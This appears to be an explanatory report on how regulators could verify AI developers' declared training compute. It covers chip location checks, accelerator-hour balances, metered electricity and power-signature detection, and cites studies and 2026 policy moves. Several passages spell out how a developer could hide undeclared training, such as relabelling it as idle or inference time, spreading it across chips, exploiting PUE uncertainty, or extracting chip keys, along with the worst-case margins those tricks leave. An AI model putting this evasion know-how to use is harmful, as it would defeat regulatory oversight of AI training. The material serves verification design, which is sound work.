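Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. Transformer contrasted his claim with a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

A verifier of training compute needs to know where the chips end up. A diverted shipment of 10,000 GPUs, if they matched the chips in the example claim, could supply the omitted 2.5 million hours in ten and a half days, and the buyer would have a strong reason to leave them out of its records. Asianet Newsable also describes a congressional report that concluded the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to build its model. A verifier who relied on lawful sales records would have missed any such chips.

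### Location checks in late 2026

Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which a "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a response with its unique key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Real networks are slower than light, which loosens the estimate, but using several landmarks narrows it. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite cost estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers.

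This method cannot check a chip until someone has installed and connected it. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. If the verifier estimates distance from ordinary network speeds, a fast private line can make a chip seem closer than it is. Scher and Thiergart worry most about the key, because anyone who extracted it could make a different chip respond in the original's place. They doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

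Governments have not yet made such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. That week, Nvidia said it would require its "neocloud" customers (newer cloud firms that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can locate processors for American government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

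Both measures apply to chips outside the United States, so neither would cover an American developer that trained domestically and understated its compute.

The Data Center Validated End User programme, formerly a source of inventory data, required its members to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald cite it as a precedent for wider record keeping. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

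### Rented, leased and shared accelerators

Suppose the example developer owns 40,000 of its accelerators and rents the other 10,000 from a cloud firm. If the cloud firm reports the 10,000 as its property and the developer reports them as capacity it can use, a regulator who adds up both returns counts them twice and overstates the total by 21.6 million accelerator-hours a quarter. It is worse if both companies leave them out, the cloud firm because a customer controls them and the developer because it does not own them. The same 21.6 million hours then go unreported, more than eight times the amount omitted from the example claim.

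Accelerators should be counted by who controlled them, not who owned them. A workable register would record, for each serial number, who controlled the chip and between which dates, and would assign the chip's hours in that period to that party.

In colocation, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. Colocation operators may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the chips, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), who also says that confidentiality agreements bind most data centre operators. Malaysia plans to make data centres declare their GPUs, but only those subject to American export controls, so the declarations would not provide a full count of the country's accelerators.

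Several parties can be connected to the same hardware, as a case in the Malaysian state of Johor shows. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* relays a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix had also pledged its computer equipment as collateral to an Alibaba subsidiary that financed Speedmatrix's parent company. YTL calls reports that its data centres helped to transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and says it provided only space, power, cooling and connectivity. If the New York Times report is right, a landlord, an operator, a user and possibly a lender could each hold some record of the chips, but probably only the operator and the user would know what the chips computed.

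The November US rule moves towards counting accelerators by use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. The rule adds together linked data centres that share work and covers access through intermediaries.

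### Estimating a fleet from outside

A verifier without access to a developer's records can still look at the developer's buildings. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company filings to track large AI sites and chip ownership. These methods are good at finding big construction projects. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centres may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

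Estimating how many chips a building holds adds more error. Estimates often start from electrical capacity, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000. At those ratings, 35 megawatts of accelerator power could run 50,000 H100s or 35,000 B200s. But an analyst would know only the site's total capacity, which also has to power cooling, networking and ordinary processors.

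Even an outside estimate accurate to 10% would leave an uncertainty of 5,000 chips on a fleet of 50,000. Those chips provide 10.8 million accelerator-hours a quarter, over four times the omission. Outside estimates can therefore be used to find an undisclosed data centre, but they are too imprecise to confirm an omission of 2.3%.

### The accelerator-hour balance

Now suppose the count succeeds, and the verifier knows that the developer had exactly 50,000 accelerators for the whole quarter. Every hour must then have gone somewhere:

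installed accelerators × hours = declared training + declared inference + research + idle and failed time + unexplained residual

Inference means running finished models, mostly to answer users. The table fills in the balance with invented figures, in millions of accelerator-hours.

| Use over 90 days | What happened | Report that leaves a gap | Report that hides the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the declared model | 8.33 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
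| Inference | 54.00 | 54.00 | 54.00 |
| Research and other training | 27.00 | 27.00 | 27.00 |
| Idle and failed time | 18.67 | 18.67 | 21.17 |
| Unexplained residual | 0 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Total | 108.00 | 108.00 | 108.00 |

A developer that omits 2.5 million hours of use from its report will have to explain the gap unless it also adjusts its other figures. It could close the gap by raising its reported idle and failed time from 17.3% to 19.6% of the total, which would not look unusual. Occupancy at Meta's two research clusters differed by two percentage points, equivalent to 2.16 million hours on this fleet. An honest company could make an error of that size by recording its idle time badly.

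The problem grows with the size of the fleet. At the example claim's peak rate and utilisation, a complete training run of 1e25 FLOP, the European threshold, takes 6.94 million accelerator-hours.

| Accelerators | Hours in 90 days | Omitted 2.5 million hours | A whole run of 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.6 million | 11.6% | 32% |
| 50,000 | 108 million | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| 200,000 | 432 million | 0.6% | 1.6% |
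| 1,000,000 | 2.16 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A million such accelerators provide enough accelerator-hours for a threshold-size run in about seven hours. The quarterly balance is therefore least sensitive to an unreported run of that size at the largest developers, which are also the most able to train models above the threshold.

A verifier can recover some sensitivity by calculating the balance separately for each cluster and day. If the omitted work ran on 10,000 accelerators, it took a little over ten days. To report it as idle time, the developer would have to claim that a fifth of its fleet sat unused for ten consecutive days, which is much harder to believe than a slightly higher average idle rate for the quarter. The developer could avoid this by spreading the work over about 1,160 accelerators for the whole quarter, but that part of the training would then take 90 days instead of ten.

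### Checking the declared uses

Scher and Thiergart call this kind of reconciliation "compute accounting". A data centre operator adds up the uses that a verifier has confirmed, compares the total with the chips' full capacity, and argues that too few hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) develop the method further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Both proposals are meant for treaties between states. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a commercial version in which cloud firms total each customer's jobs, check the sum against billed accelerator-hours and report twice a year.

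The method depends on confirming each use, because false entries can still add up to the correct total. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that attributes 80% of its compute to inference and 20% to training while using the entire facility for one large training run. On the example fleet, the false inference entry would cover 86.4 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilisation that is 1.2e26 FLOP, enough to exceed both the Californian and European thresholds, yet the residual would be zero. A developer could also describe successive stages of one large run as several unrelated smaller runs.

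Confirming that a declared run took place still leaves the question of how many hours to credit it with. Baker and colleagues would calculate them from the operations the run required:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

They note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% for the declared 8.4e24 FLOP and credits the developer with 5.83 million hours. If the run actually reached 50%, it needed only 4.67 million hours, leaving 1.17 million free for undeclared work. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume a high utilisation. But if the verifier assumes 50%, an honest developer that ran at 40% will raise a false alarm over 1.17 million hours it cannot explain, almost half the size of the omission the verifier is looking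 for.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping honest developers reach it. They also consider measuring the operations the chips executed instead of the hours. The verifier must then allow for recomputation, which raises the count by half in an example from Scher and Thiergart.

Showing that chips could not have taken part in a large training run is sometimes easier than proving what they did. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing accelerators into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text to and from users, but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange when they train one model together. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. If all the inference in the example ran in such pods, the verifier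 could set aside 54 million hours, and the omitted training's share of the hours left to check would rise from 2.3% to 4.6%.

Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across slow connections could defeat these limits, and that the limits might also block legitimate services that handle images or video. Compute claims are also harder to verify because a pod that can answer users can generate training data, and that work may count towards a new model's training compute.

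## Bounding training compute from metered electricity

A count of accelerators shows how many hours of chip time a developer had available, but not whether the chips were working. Electricity use gives some evidence of whether they were. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a server with eight H100 chips draws about 1.8 kilowatts (kW) when idle and averages up to 7.8 kW when training a language model. A developer that reports busy machines as idle will therefore use more electricity than its report implies. A verifier can also try to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used, but the estimate is much less precise than the meter reading.

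### From a meter reading to FLOP

The verifier starts with the electricity a site used over some period and divides it by PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity to the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. The verifier then subtracts what idle machines, storage and ordinary servers used, and divides the rest by the energy needed for one operation:

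training compute = (metered energy ÷ PUE − idle and non-accelerator load) ÷ energy per operation

Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. One gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 3.6e12 joules.

For the example claim, suppose each accelerator draws 1.2 kW, including its share of the server, and the site's PUE is 1.2. The declared 5.83 million accelerator-hours then use 7.0 GWh at the computing equipment and 8.4 GWh at the site's meter. The omitted 2.5 million hours add 3.6 GWh at the meter, for a true total of 12.0 GWh.

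The verifier divides the declared run's 8.4 GWh by 1.2 to get 7.0 GWh, or 2.52e13 joules. At 40% utilisation, each accelerator performs 4e14 required operations a second while drawing 1,200 joules a second, so each operation uses 3.0 pJ. Dividing 2.52e13 joules by 3.0 pJ gives 8.4e24 FLOP. With these assumptions, each metered GWh corresponds to 1e24 FLOP.

The 3.0 pJ figure already includes the power the servers would draw at idle, so the verifier must not subtract that power separately. Based on the idle figure from Newkirk and colleagues, idle power accounts for about 1.3 GWh of the declared run's energy. Subtracting it and still dividing by 3.0 pJ would give 6.8e24 FLOP, which is 19% too low. A verifier who subtracts idle power needs an energy per operation that also excludes it, about 2.4 pJ in this case.

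Uncertainty about PUE can cause errors of a similar size. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) gives a typical range of 1.1 to 1.6. If the verifier knew only that range, 8.4 GWh at the meter could represent anything from 6.3e24 to 9.2e24 FLOP. The boundary between computing and cooling is also slightly arbitrary. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment because they run on the server's power supply, so a site that replaces them with liquid cooling can change its PUE without changing its computing.

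### Why the result is a range

Energy per operation varies with the chip, the number format, the clock speed and how well the software keeps the chip busy. Makin and Maliakkal cite experiments in which limiting GPUs to 90% of peak power reduced energy use by 12% to 15% and lengthened training by 3%. They also repeat a claim that the H100 does three times as much work per watt as the older A100, so a site with both chips needs a separate energy-per-operation figure for each.

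The table shows how the choice affects the example claim.

| Energy per operation | Conditions that would produce it | FLOP from 8.4 GWh | FLOP from 12.0 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 pJ | 1.2 kW at 30% utilisation | 6.3e24 | 9.0e24 |
| 3.0 pJ | 1.2 kW at 40% utilisation | 8.4e24 | 1.2e25 |
| 2.4 pJ | 1.2 kW at 50% utilisation | 1.05e25 | 1.5e25 |
| 1.5 pJ | 1.2 kW at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit numbers at twice the peak rate | 1.7e25 | 2.4e25 |

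The most computation that a given amount of electricity could have supported depends on the lowest plausible energy per operation. To show that a run using 8.4 GWh stayed below the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP, the verifier would have to rule out an energy per operation below about 2.5 pJ. Evidence that such chips typically use 3.0 pJ would not be enough, because a well-tuned run could use less.

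Metered electricity is poor evidence that a developer did at least a certain amount of training. Chips can use power while waiting for data, repeating lost work or doing something unrelated, so a developer can use a lot of electricity with very little training of the declared model. Recomputation also uses electricity, so in the example from Scher and Thiergart, the metered electricity corresponds to 1.5e25 operations even though the developer correctly declares 1e25.

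Environmental researchers run the same calculation in reverse, estimating electricity use from training compute. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated the emissions from training 5,227 widely downloaded open models. Where a developer had not published energy figures, they estimated the model's training FLOP, divided it by the chip's speed to get training time, and multiplied that time by rated power and PUE to get energy use. They put total emissions at about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, plus or minus 24,000 (40%).

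Their formula multiplies power by a utilisation factor and divides time by the same factor, so the two cancel out. This assumes that a chip running at half speed draws half the power, but in practice it draws more. In one image-classification run that Newkirk and colleagues examined, monitoring software showed 36% GPU utilisation, but the server drew 4.6 kW, about 59% of the power it used to train a language model. Inefficient runs therefore use more energy per operation than this method assumes.

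### How accurately power can be predicted

Newkirk and colleagues wanted a better way to predict a server's power draw than using its rated maximum. They combined measurements of one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that had recorded power on up to 64 such servers at once. The combined data contained 116,646 readings from nine training jobs.

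They then estimated each job's energy from its known duration. Using the server's rated power of 10.2 kW gave an average error of 37%, while using only the GPUs' rated power gave 27%. A model calibrated to the measurements reduced the average error to 11.5%. The error was lower, at 5.4%, on four jobs they had left out of the calibration, probably because those jobs kept the chips busier.

For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, the calibrated model predicts 49 GWh, while rated power gives 68 GWh. The 19 GWh gap is about five times the electricity for the hours omitted from the example claim. Newkirk and colleagues caution that commercial runs, which use tens of thousands of GPUs, may behave differently from the servers they studied.

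A verifier who used the calibrated model to estimate operations from energy could be off by more than the model's 11.5% error in predicting energy. The model starts from idle power and adds an amount that rises with the operations in each training step, then levels off. Near the top of that curve, very different jobs draw almost the same power. Servers training a GPT-3-sized model performed about 41 times as many operations per step as servers fine-tuning Llama 70B, but average power was 7.67 kW for the first job and 7.73 kW for the second. The steps may have taken very different lengths of time, so neither the operations per step nor the power readings show which job ran faster.

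These measurements also suggest that 1.2 kW is high for an H100. A server averaging 7.8 kW uses just under 1 kW per GPU. Shared storage and other equipment would add to that, and newer chips draw more. If the accelerators in the example claim drew 0.97 kW, all 8.33 million hours would use 9.7 GWh at the meter. A verifier who assumed 1.2 kW would convert this to 9.7e24 FLOP and wrongly place the model below the European threshold.

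### One run or a whole site

The example claim is much easier to check with a meter on the cluster that trained the model. Training for the declared hours should have used 8.4 GWh, but the meter would show 12.0 GWh, or 43% more. That gap is suspicious when the average error is 11.5%, but it would not be with the 37% average error from rated power.

A site of 50,000 busy accelerators uses about 156 GWh in a 90-day quarter. The omitted 3.6 GWh is 2.3% of that total, the same proportion as the omitted hours. A 5% error in the total would be 7.8 GWh, or about 7.8e24 FLOP, which is more than twice the omission and nearly as much as the developer declared for the whole model. Utility meters are usually far more accurate than that, but converting the total to training compute also requires estimates of PUE, idle power and the electricity used by other equipment. Assuming a PUE of 1.23 when the true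 value was 1.20 would by itself account for the missing electricity.

As with accelerator-hours, checking shorter periods makes omitted work easier to detect, particularly when the developer says the machines were idle. If 10,000 accelerators did the omitted work in a little over ten days, they drew 14.4 megawatts (MW) at the meter. At the idle power Newkirk and colleagues measured, the same machines would have drawn about 2.7 MW. On a site that draws at most 72 MW, a slightly wrong PUE would not easily explain a difference of 11.7 MW for ten days. The readings would contradict the claim that the machines were idle, and the shape of the power trace may help identify the work as training, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes.

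### How much computation a power reading leaves open

Average errors from ordinary jobs do not tell a verifier how wrong the estimate could be in the worst case, when the developer controls the workload and may be misreporting it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate this for a single accelerator. Their starting point is:

P = r × F + P₀

The power a machine draws is P = P₀ + rF, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the overhead that the machine draws regardless of how much it computes. A verifier can measure P but not F, r, or P₀. The same power draw can come from a small number of operations that each use a lot of energy or a large number that each use little.

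To find out how much r varies, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, the main type of arithmetic in AI, on an Nvidia A100. They tested 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location. Energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ with 16-bit numbers, and from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ across all formats, a factor of about 25. Number format changed energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, data values by a factor of 1.88, and memory location by a factor of only 1.04. The 16-bit figures are lower than the example claim's 3.0 pJ because they cover only the chip, not the server around it, and because the tests kept the chip working near full speed.

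The overhead also varied. The idle card drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, and allowing for meter error widened this 33.3-watt range to 41.2 watts.

Kimpson and colleagues also needed the minimum energy an additional operation uses. They ran a fixed amount of declared work in a fixed ten-second period, added more and more computation, and measured how the total energy rose. Each extra operation used at least 0.51 pJ with 8-bit numbers and 0.76 pJ with 16-bit numbers. Dividing the chip's total energy by its total operations would have given a higher figure, because that total includes energy the chip would have used without the extra operations.

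The paper's result is a quantity called beta, which is the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the power reading, as a fraction of the machine's capacity over the period at its peak rate in the declared format. A beta of 0.5 means that the reading cannot exclude undeclared work equal to half that capacity.

Two limits determine beta. The first is energy. An honest run can cost anything between the lowest and highest plausible energy per operation, and the verifier cannot treat energy within that range as evidence of undeclared work. Dividing this uncertain energy by the lowest cost of an extra operation gives the most undeclared operations it could have paid for. The second limit is time, since extra work has to fit into whatever capacity the declared work left free. Beta is the smaller of the two:

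β(h) = min[ s × h + b, γ × (1 − h) ]

The symbols, with the A100 values for declared 16-bit work and undeclared 8-bit work, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | A100 value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the machine's peak capacity that the declared work used | 0 to 1 |
| s | Uncertainty in the declared cost per operation, divided by the lowest cost of an extra operation | (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 |
| b | Uncertainty in overhead, divided by the power needed to run extra operations at the declared format's peak rate | 41.2 ÷ 159 = 0.26 |
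| γ | Peak rate of the undeclared format divided by that of the declared format | 2 |

The energy limit rises as the declared work increases, because there is more energy whose cost is uncertain. The time limit falls, because less of the machine is free. Beta is therefore largest where the two meet:

β* = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ) = 2 × 2.40 ÷ 4.14 = 1.16

This happens when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. Beta can exceed 1 because the A100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers is double its 16-bit rate. If the undeclared work also used 16-bit numbers, the worst case would be 0.66.

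The formula may be too pessimistic because it assumes the worst value of every quantity at once, which a real machine may not reach. Kimpson and colleagues therefore looked for real pairs of runs with the same declared work and closely matching total energy. In the most extreme pair they found, one run performed additional operations equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, yet its energy was still within the scatter expected of the other. The formula gives a limit of 0.72 for the same declared work. The true worst case for this setup therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too high for power alone to be a reliable check.

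### What lowers the bound

The figure of 1.16 is for a verifier who already has a perfect meter, knows that the declared work took place and has confirmed its number format. Kimpson and colleagues then add more information or assumptions, each on top of the last.

| What the verifier adds | What has to be true | Worst-case beta |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed 16-bit format for the declared work | The meter is perfect and the declared work really ran | 1.16 |
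| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by re-running it | The chip's clock speed and memory use are known, and the cost transfers between machines to within 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 |
| A higher minimum cost for undeclared work | The undeclared work costs at least as much as two transformer workloads measured on an A100 | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for overhead | The card was in use throughout, with its data in memory | 0.059 |

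Re-running the work helps because the verifier no longer has to allow for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The 0.05 pJ allowance is an assumption with some support. The researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2% or 3%. They did not measure the difference between other kinds of hardware, and an allowance of 0.2 pJ would raise beta from 0.34 to about 0.54.

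The condition about clock speed is harder to meet. Voltage changes with clock speed, and energy per operation changes with voltage, so re-running the work leaves beta at about 1 if the verifier does not know the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing the clock speed is ready to deploy. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency, but leave this for future work.

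The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from a different assumption about the undeclared work. The minimum of 0.51 pJ per operation came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. The researchers therefore measured part of a small language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. This used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, so the same uncertain energy could power only about a fifth as many operations. The researchers do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, so an auditor who relied on 0.071 would need some other reason to think that the undeclared work did.

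Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from the overhead. If a trusted instrument on site measured the overhead directly, beta would fall to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues tested only one GPU model and offer no formula for a whole facility, so these fractions may not carry over to the example claim. If they do, they have to be compared with peak capacity, not with hours. The omitted 3.6e24 FLOP is 12% of the peak capacity of the chips that trained the model, counting only the 8.33 million hours they spent on it. A beta of 0.059 would be low enough to expose that omission, but 0.34 would be too high. For all 50,000 accelerators over the quarter, the omission is only 0.9% of peak capacity, and even a beta of 0.030 would be too high to expose it.

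The real bounds could be wider or narrower than these. The researchers could not vary the A100's clock speed, and they read its energy from a counter on the chip with no published accuracy. A separate meter on the power supply would also pick up cooling and conversion losses, which adds uncertainty. But they used only the total energy for each period, and a verifier might learn more from readings taken over time because there are limits on how quickly a chip can change its power draw.

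### Which electricity records exist

The utility's records are probably the most useful for a whole site. Utilities commonly bill large customers using interval meters, which record consumption at fixed intervals, such as every 15 minutes or every hour. The utility and its customer can both see the readings, but an outside verifier would normally need the customer's consent or a legal power to obtain them. A site's booked capacity is a poor substitute for these readings. An employee of a Virginia utility told Newkirk and colleagues that when a facility claims 100 MW of computing load, planners do not know how much electricity it will use.

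A data centre operator may have separate meters for each room, row or rack. Their records could isolate the 12.0 GWh for a single model, but they belong to the operator, so a developer that runs its own data centre controls them.

Rules adopted in 2024 under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive require data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing load to report each year their total electricity use and the electricity used by computing equipment. Anyone with access to a site's report can therefore calculate its PUE, but the public sees only aggregated figures. The European Commission, which also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, collects the reports for energy policy. Their annual totals are too coarse to check most compute claims. For example, the omitted 3.6 GWh would be about 0.6% of a year's electricity at the 50,000-accelerator site.

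The United States has less data from individual sites. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, runs ten electric power surveys. These go to organisations that produce, transmit, deliver or sell electricity (EIA, 2025). National estimates of data centre consumption come mostly from models. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026) bases its estimate on equipment shipments, expected power per device and simulated cooling. It projects that data centres will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of American electricity in 2030. That range may be adequate for planning power stations, but the method does not show how much electricity a particular site used.

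EIA is trying to collect better figures on data centre energy use. In March 2026, it announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres (EIA, 2026). It asked each company to report on at least one site. In November it proposed an annual survey of every data centre with at least 1 MW of computing capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027, and will publish the results only in aggregate.

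The notice does not specify whether companies must respond, but in April Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) released a reply in which EIA said it planned a mandatory survey. In 2024, EIA used emergency authority to survey a related industry, cryptocurrency mining, but halted the survey after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. Even a mandatory survey may be of little use for checking compute claims, because the confidentiality law that covers the proposed survey allows identifiable answers to be used only for statistical purposes.

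商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on foreign coverage, says that US federal regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more, including in PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States. Such a list would include the 50,000-accelerator site, which uses 72 MW, but not a separate site with only the 10,000 accelerators that trained the model, which would use 14.4 MW.

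### On-site generation and shared sites

A utility meter measures only the electricity that a site takes from the grid. If the site also has gas turbines, solar panels or batteries, the verifier has to add what they supplied:

site consumption = grid imports + on-site generation − exports − net charging of batteries

Generation missing from the balance can matter even when it is small compared with the site's load. A generator averaging about 1.7 MW over the quarter would produce the 3.6 GWh in question. To complete the balance, the verifier needs readings from the generators' own meters, which it can compare with fuel deliveries. Batteries are less of a problem for quarterly totals because they return most of the electricity they take in, but they can smooth out a site's load and make short-term readings harder to interpret. Operators may install them to smooth the load so that it doesn't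 disturb the grid.

In a shared building, the utility's meter covers every tenant. The landlord can measure each tenant's computing load separately, but has to divide the electricity for cooling and power distribution by some rule. Suppose a developer with 10,000 accelerators rents space in a building that draws 72 MW. Its computing equipment uses 12 MW, so at the building's average PUE of 1.2, its share of the total is 14.4 MW. If its denser machines need more cooling than the other tenants' machines, the average understates its share. The verifier can avoid this problem by using the tenant's own meter and leaving out PUE.

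The same approach works for a developer that trains at several sites. The verifier can add up the readings from the computing equipment at each site without reconciling different cooling systems. But the total will omit any site the developer has not disclosed, however accurate the other meters are.

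## Recognising training from its power signature

Total electricity use gives only a loose limit on the number of operations, as Kimpson and colleagues showed with beta. A cluster training a large model draws power in a regular rhythm, which is visible in readings taken several times a second. A verifier can use this rhythm to recognise training and see when it started and stopped, but not to count the operations.

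### Where the rhythm comes from

Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every accelerator processes its own share of the data, then all of them combine their results before any can begin the next step. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results. Because they all wait at the same point, the power draw of thousands of accelerators rises and falls together instead of averaging out, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains.

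Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model training as a cycle of calculation and data exchange that repeats about once a second. In their model, calculation takes up 55% to 80% of the time, and power falls by around 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) describes deeper and slower swings, in which large clusters shed 80% to 95% of their load every few seconds. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, describe the exchange as a brief spike in power rather than a dip. A detector that looks for repetition can work with either, but it has to search the right range of frequencies, and small swings are harder to find.

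When chips serve users, the amount of work keeps changing because requests arrive at irregular times and the software adds and removes them at every step. Power may fluctuate a great deal but, unlike in training, at no single frequency. Separate servers also don't wait for each other. If 10,000 chips fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation is about 100 times that of one chip (the square root of 10,000), compared with 10,000 times if they fluctuate together.

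A verifier cannot work out the number of operations from the rhythm alone, as the example claim shows. On 10,000 accelerators, the declared run would take about 24 days. At one step a second, that is 2.1 million steps, which a verifier could roughly count from a good power record. To convert steps into FLOP, the verifier also needs the number of tokens per step (about 6.7 million here) and of active parameters. Both figures come from the developer, and the rhythm would look the same if either were wrong.

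### Four attempts to detect training

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was idling. When tested on models excluded from its training data, their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

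This classifier uses readings from a single chip, so it does not depend on the pattern created when chips in a cluster wait for each other. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which is limited by memory speed and draws a quieter current than the calculations around it. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 a second, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment.

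Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight chips in a run. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it classified ordinary workloads correctly at least 99% of the time.

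One reading a second is too infrequent to track a cycle that repeats every second, but Rahman and Tajdari could also use patterns in memory use and average power. But the operator controls the software that handles the readings. Their result therefore holds only if the chip prevents the operator from altering the readings or replaying old ones, and they leave developing that hardware to others.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, an October 2026 paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, moves the sensor to the electricity supply of a whole facility. The operator does not control the meter, but the three researchers had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a month later, Kimpson (2026) returned to a probe on a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current.

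| Study | Sensor | Data | Sample | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one GPU's supply | Measured | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip | Measured | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of other work |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Facility power meter | Simulated | 200 five-minute traces with a main training run, 200 without | At least 96% of traces | 1% of traces, set in advance |
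| Kimpson | Current probe on one GPU's supply | Measured | 23.4 hours | All 188 hidden training episodes | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |

The percentages are not directly comparable because accuracy depends on the mix of work in each test. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, 55% of the examples were training, so a classifier that labelled every example as training would have been 55% accurate.

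A small error rate can also produce many false alarms in a large fleet. In the example developer's accelerator-hour balance, inference took half the hours of 50,000 accelerators, equivalent to 25,000 chips working full time. If a classifier mistook 3.06% of that work for training, about 765 chips would appear to be training at any moment. By comparison, the omitted 2.5 million hours represent 1,160 chips training for the whole quarter. A verifier could average out random errors over many days, but not the errors from a type of inference that the classifier always mistakes for training.

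### Following a drifting frequency

The rhythm of a real training run varies. The other chips have to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test for one fixed frequency can then miss the signal. In the simulations, a standard test of this kind detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the frequency drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second.

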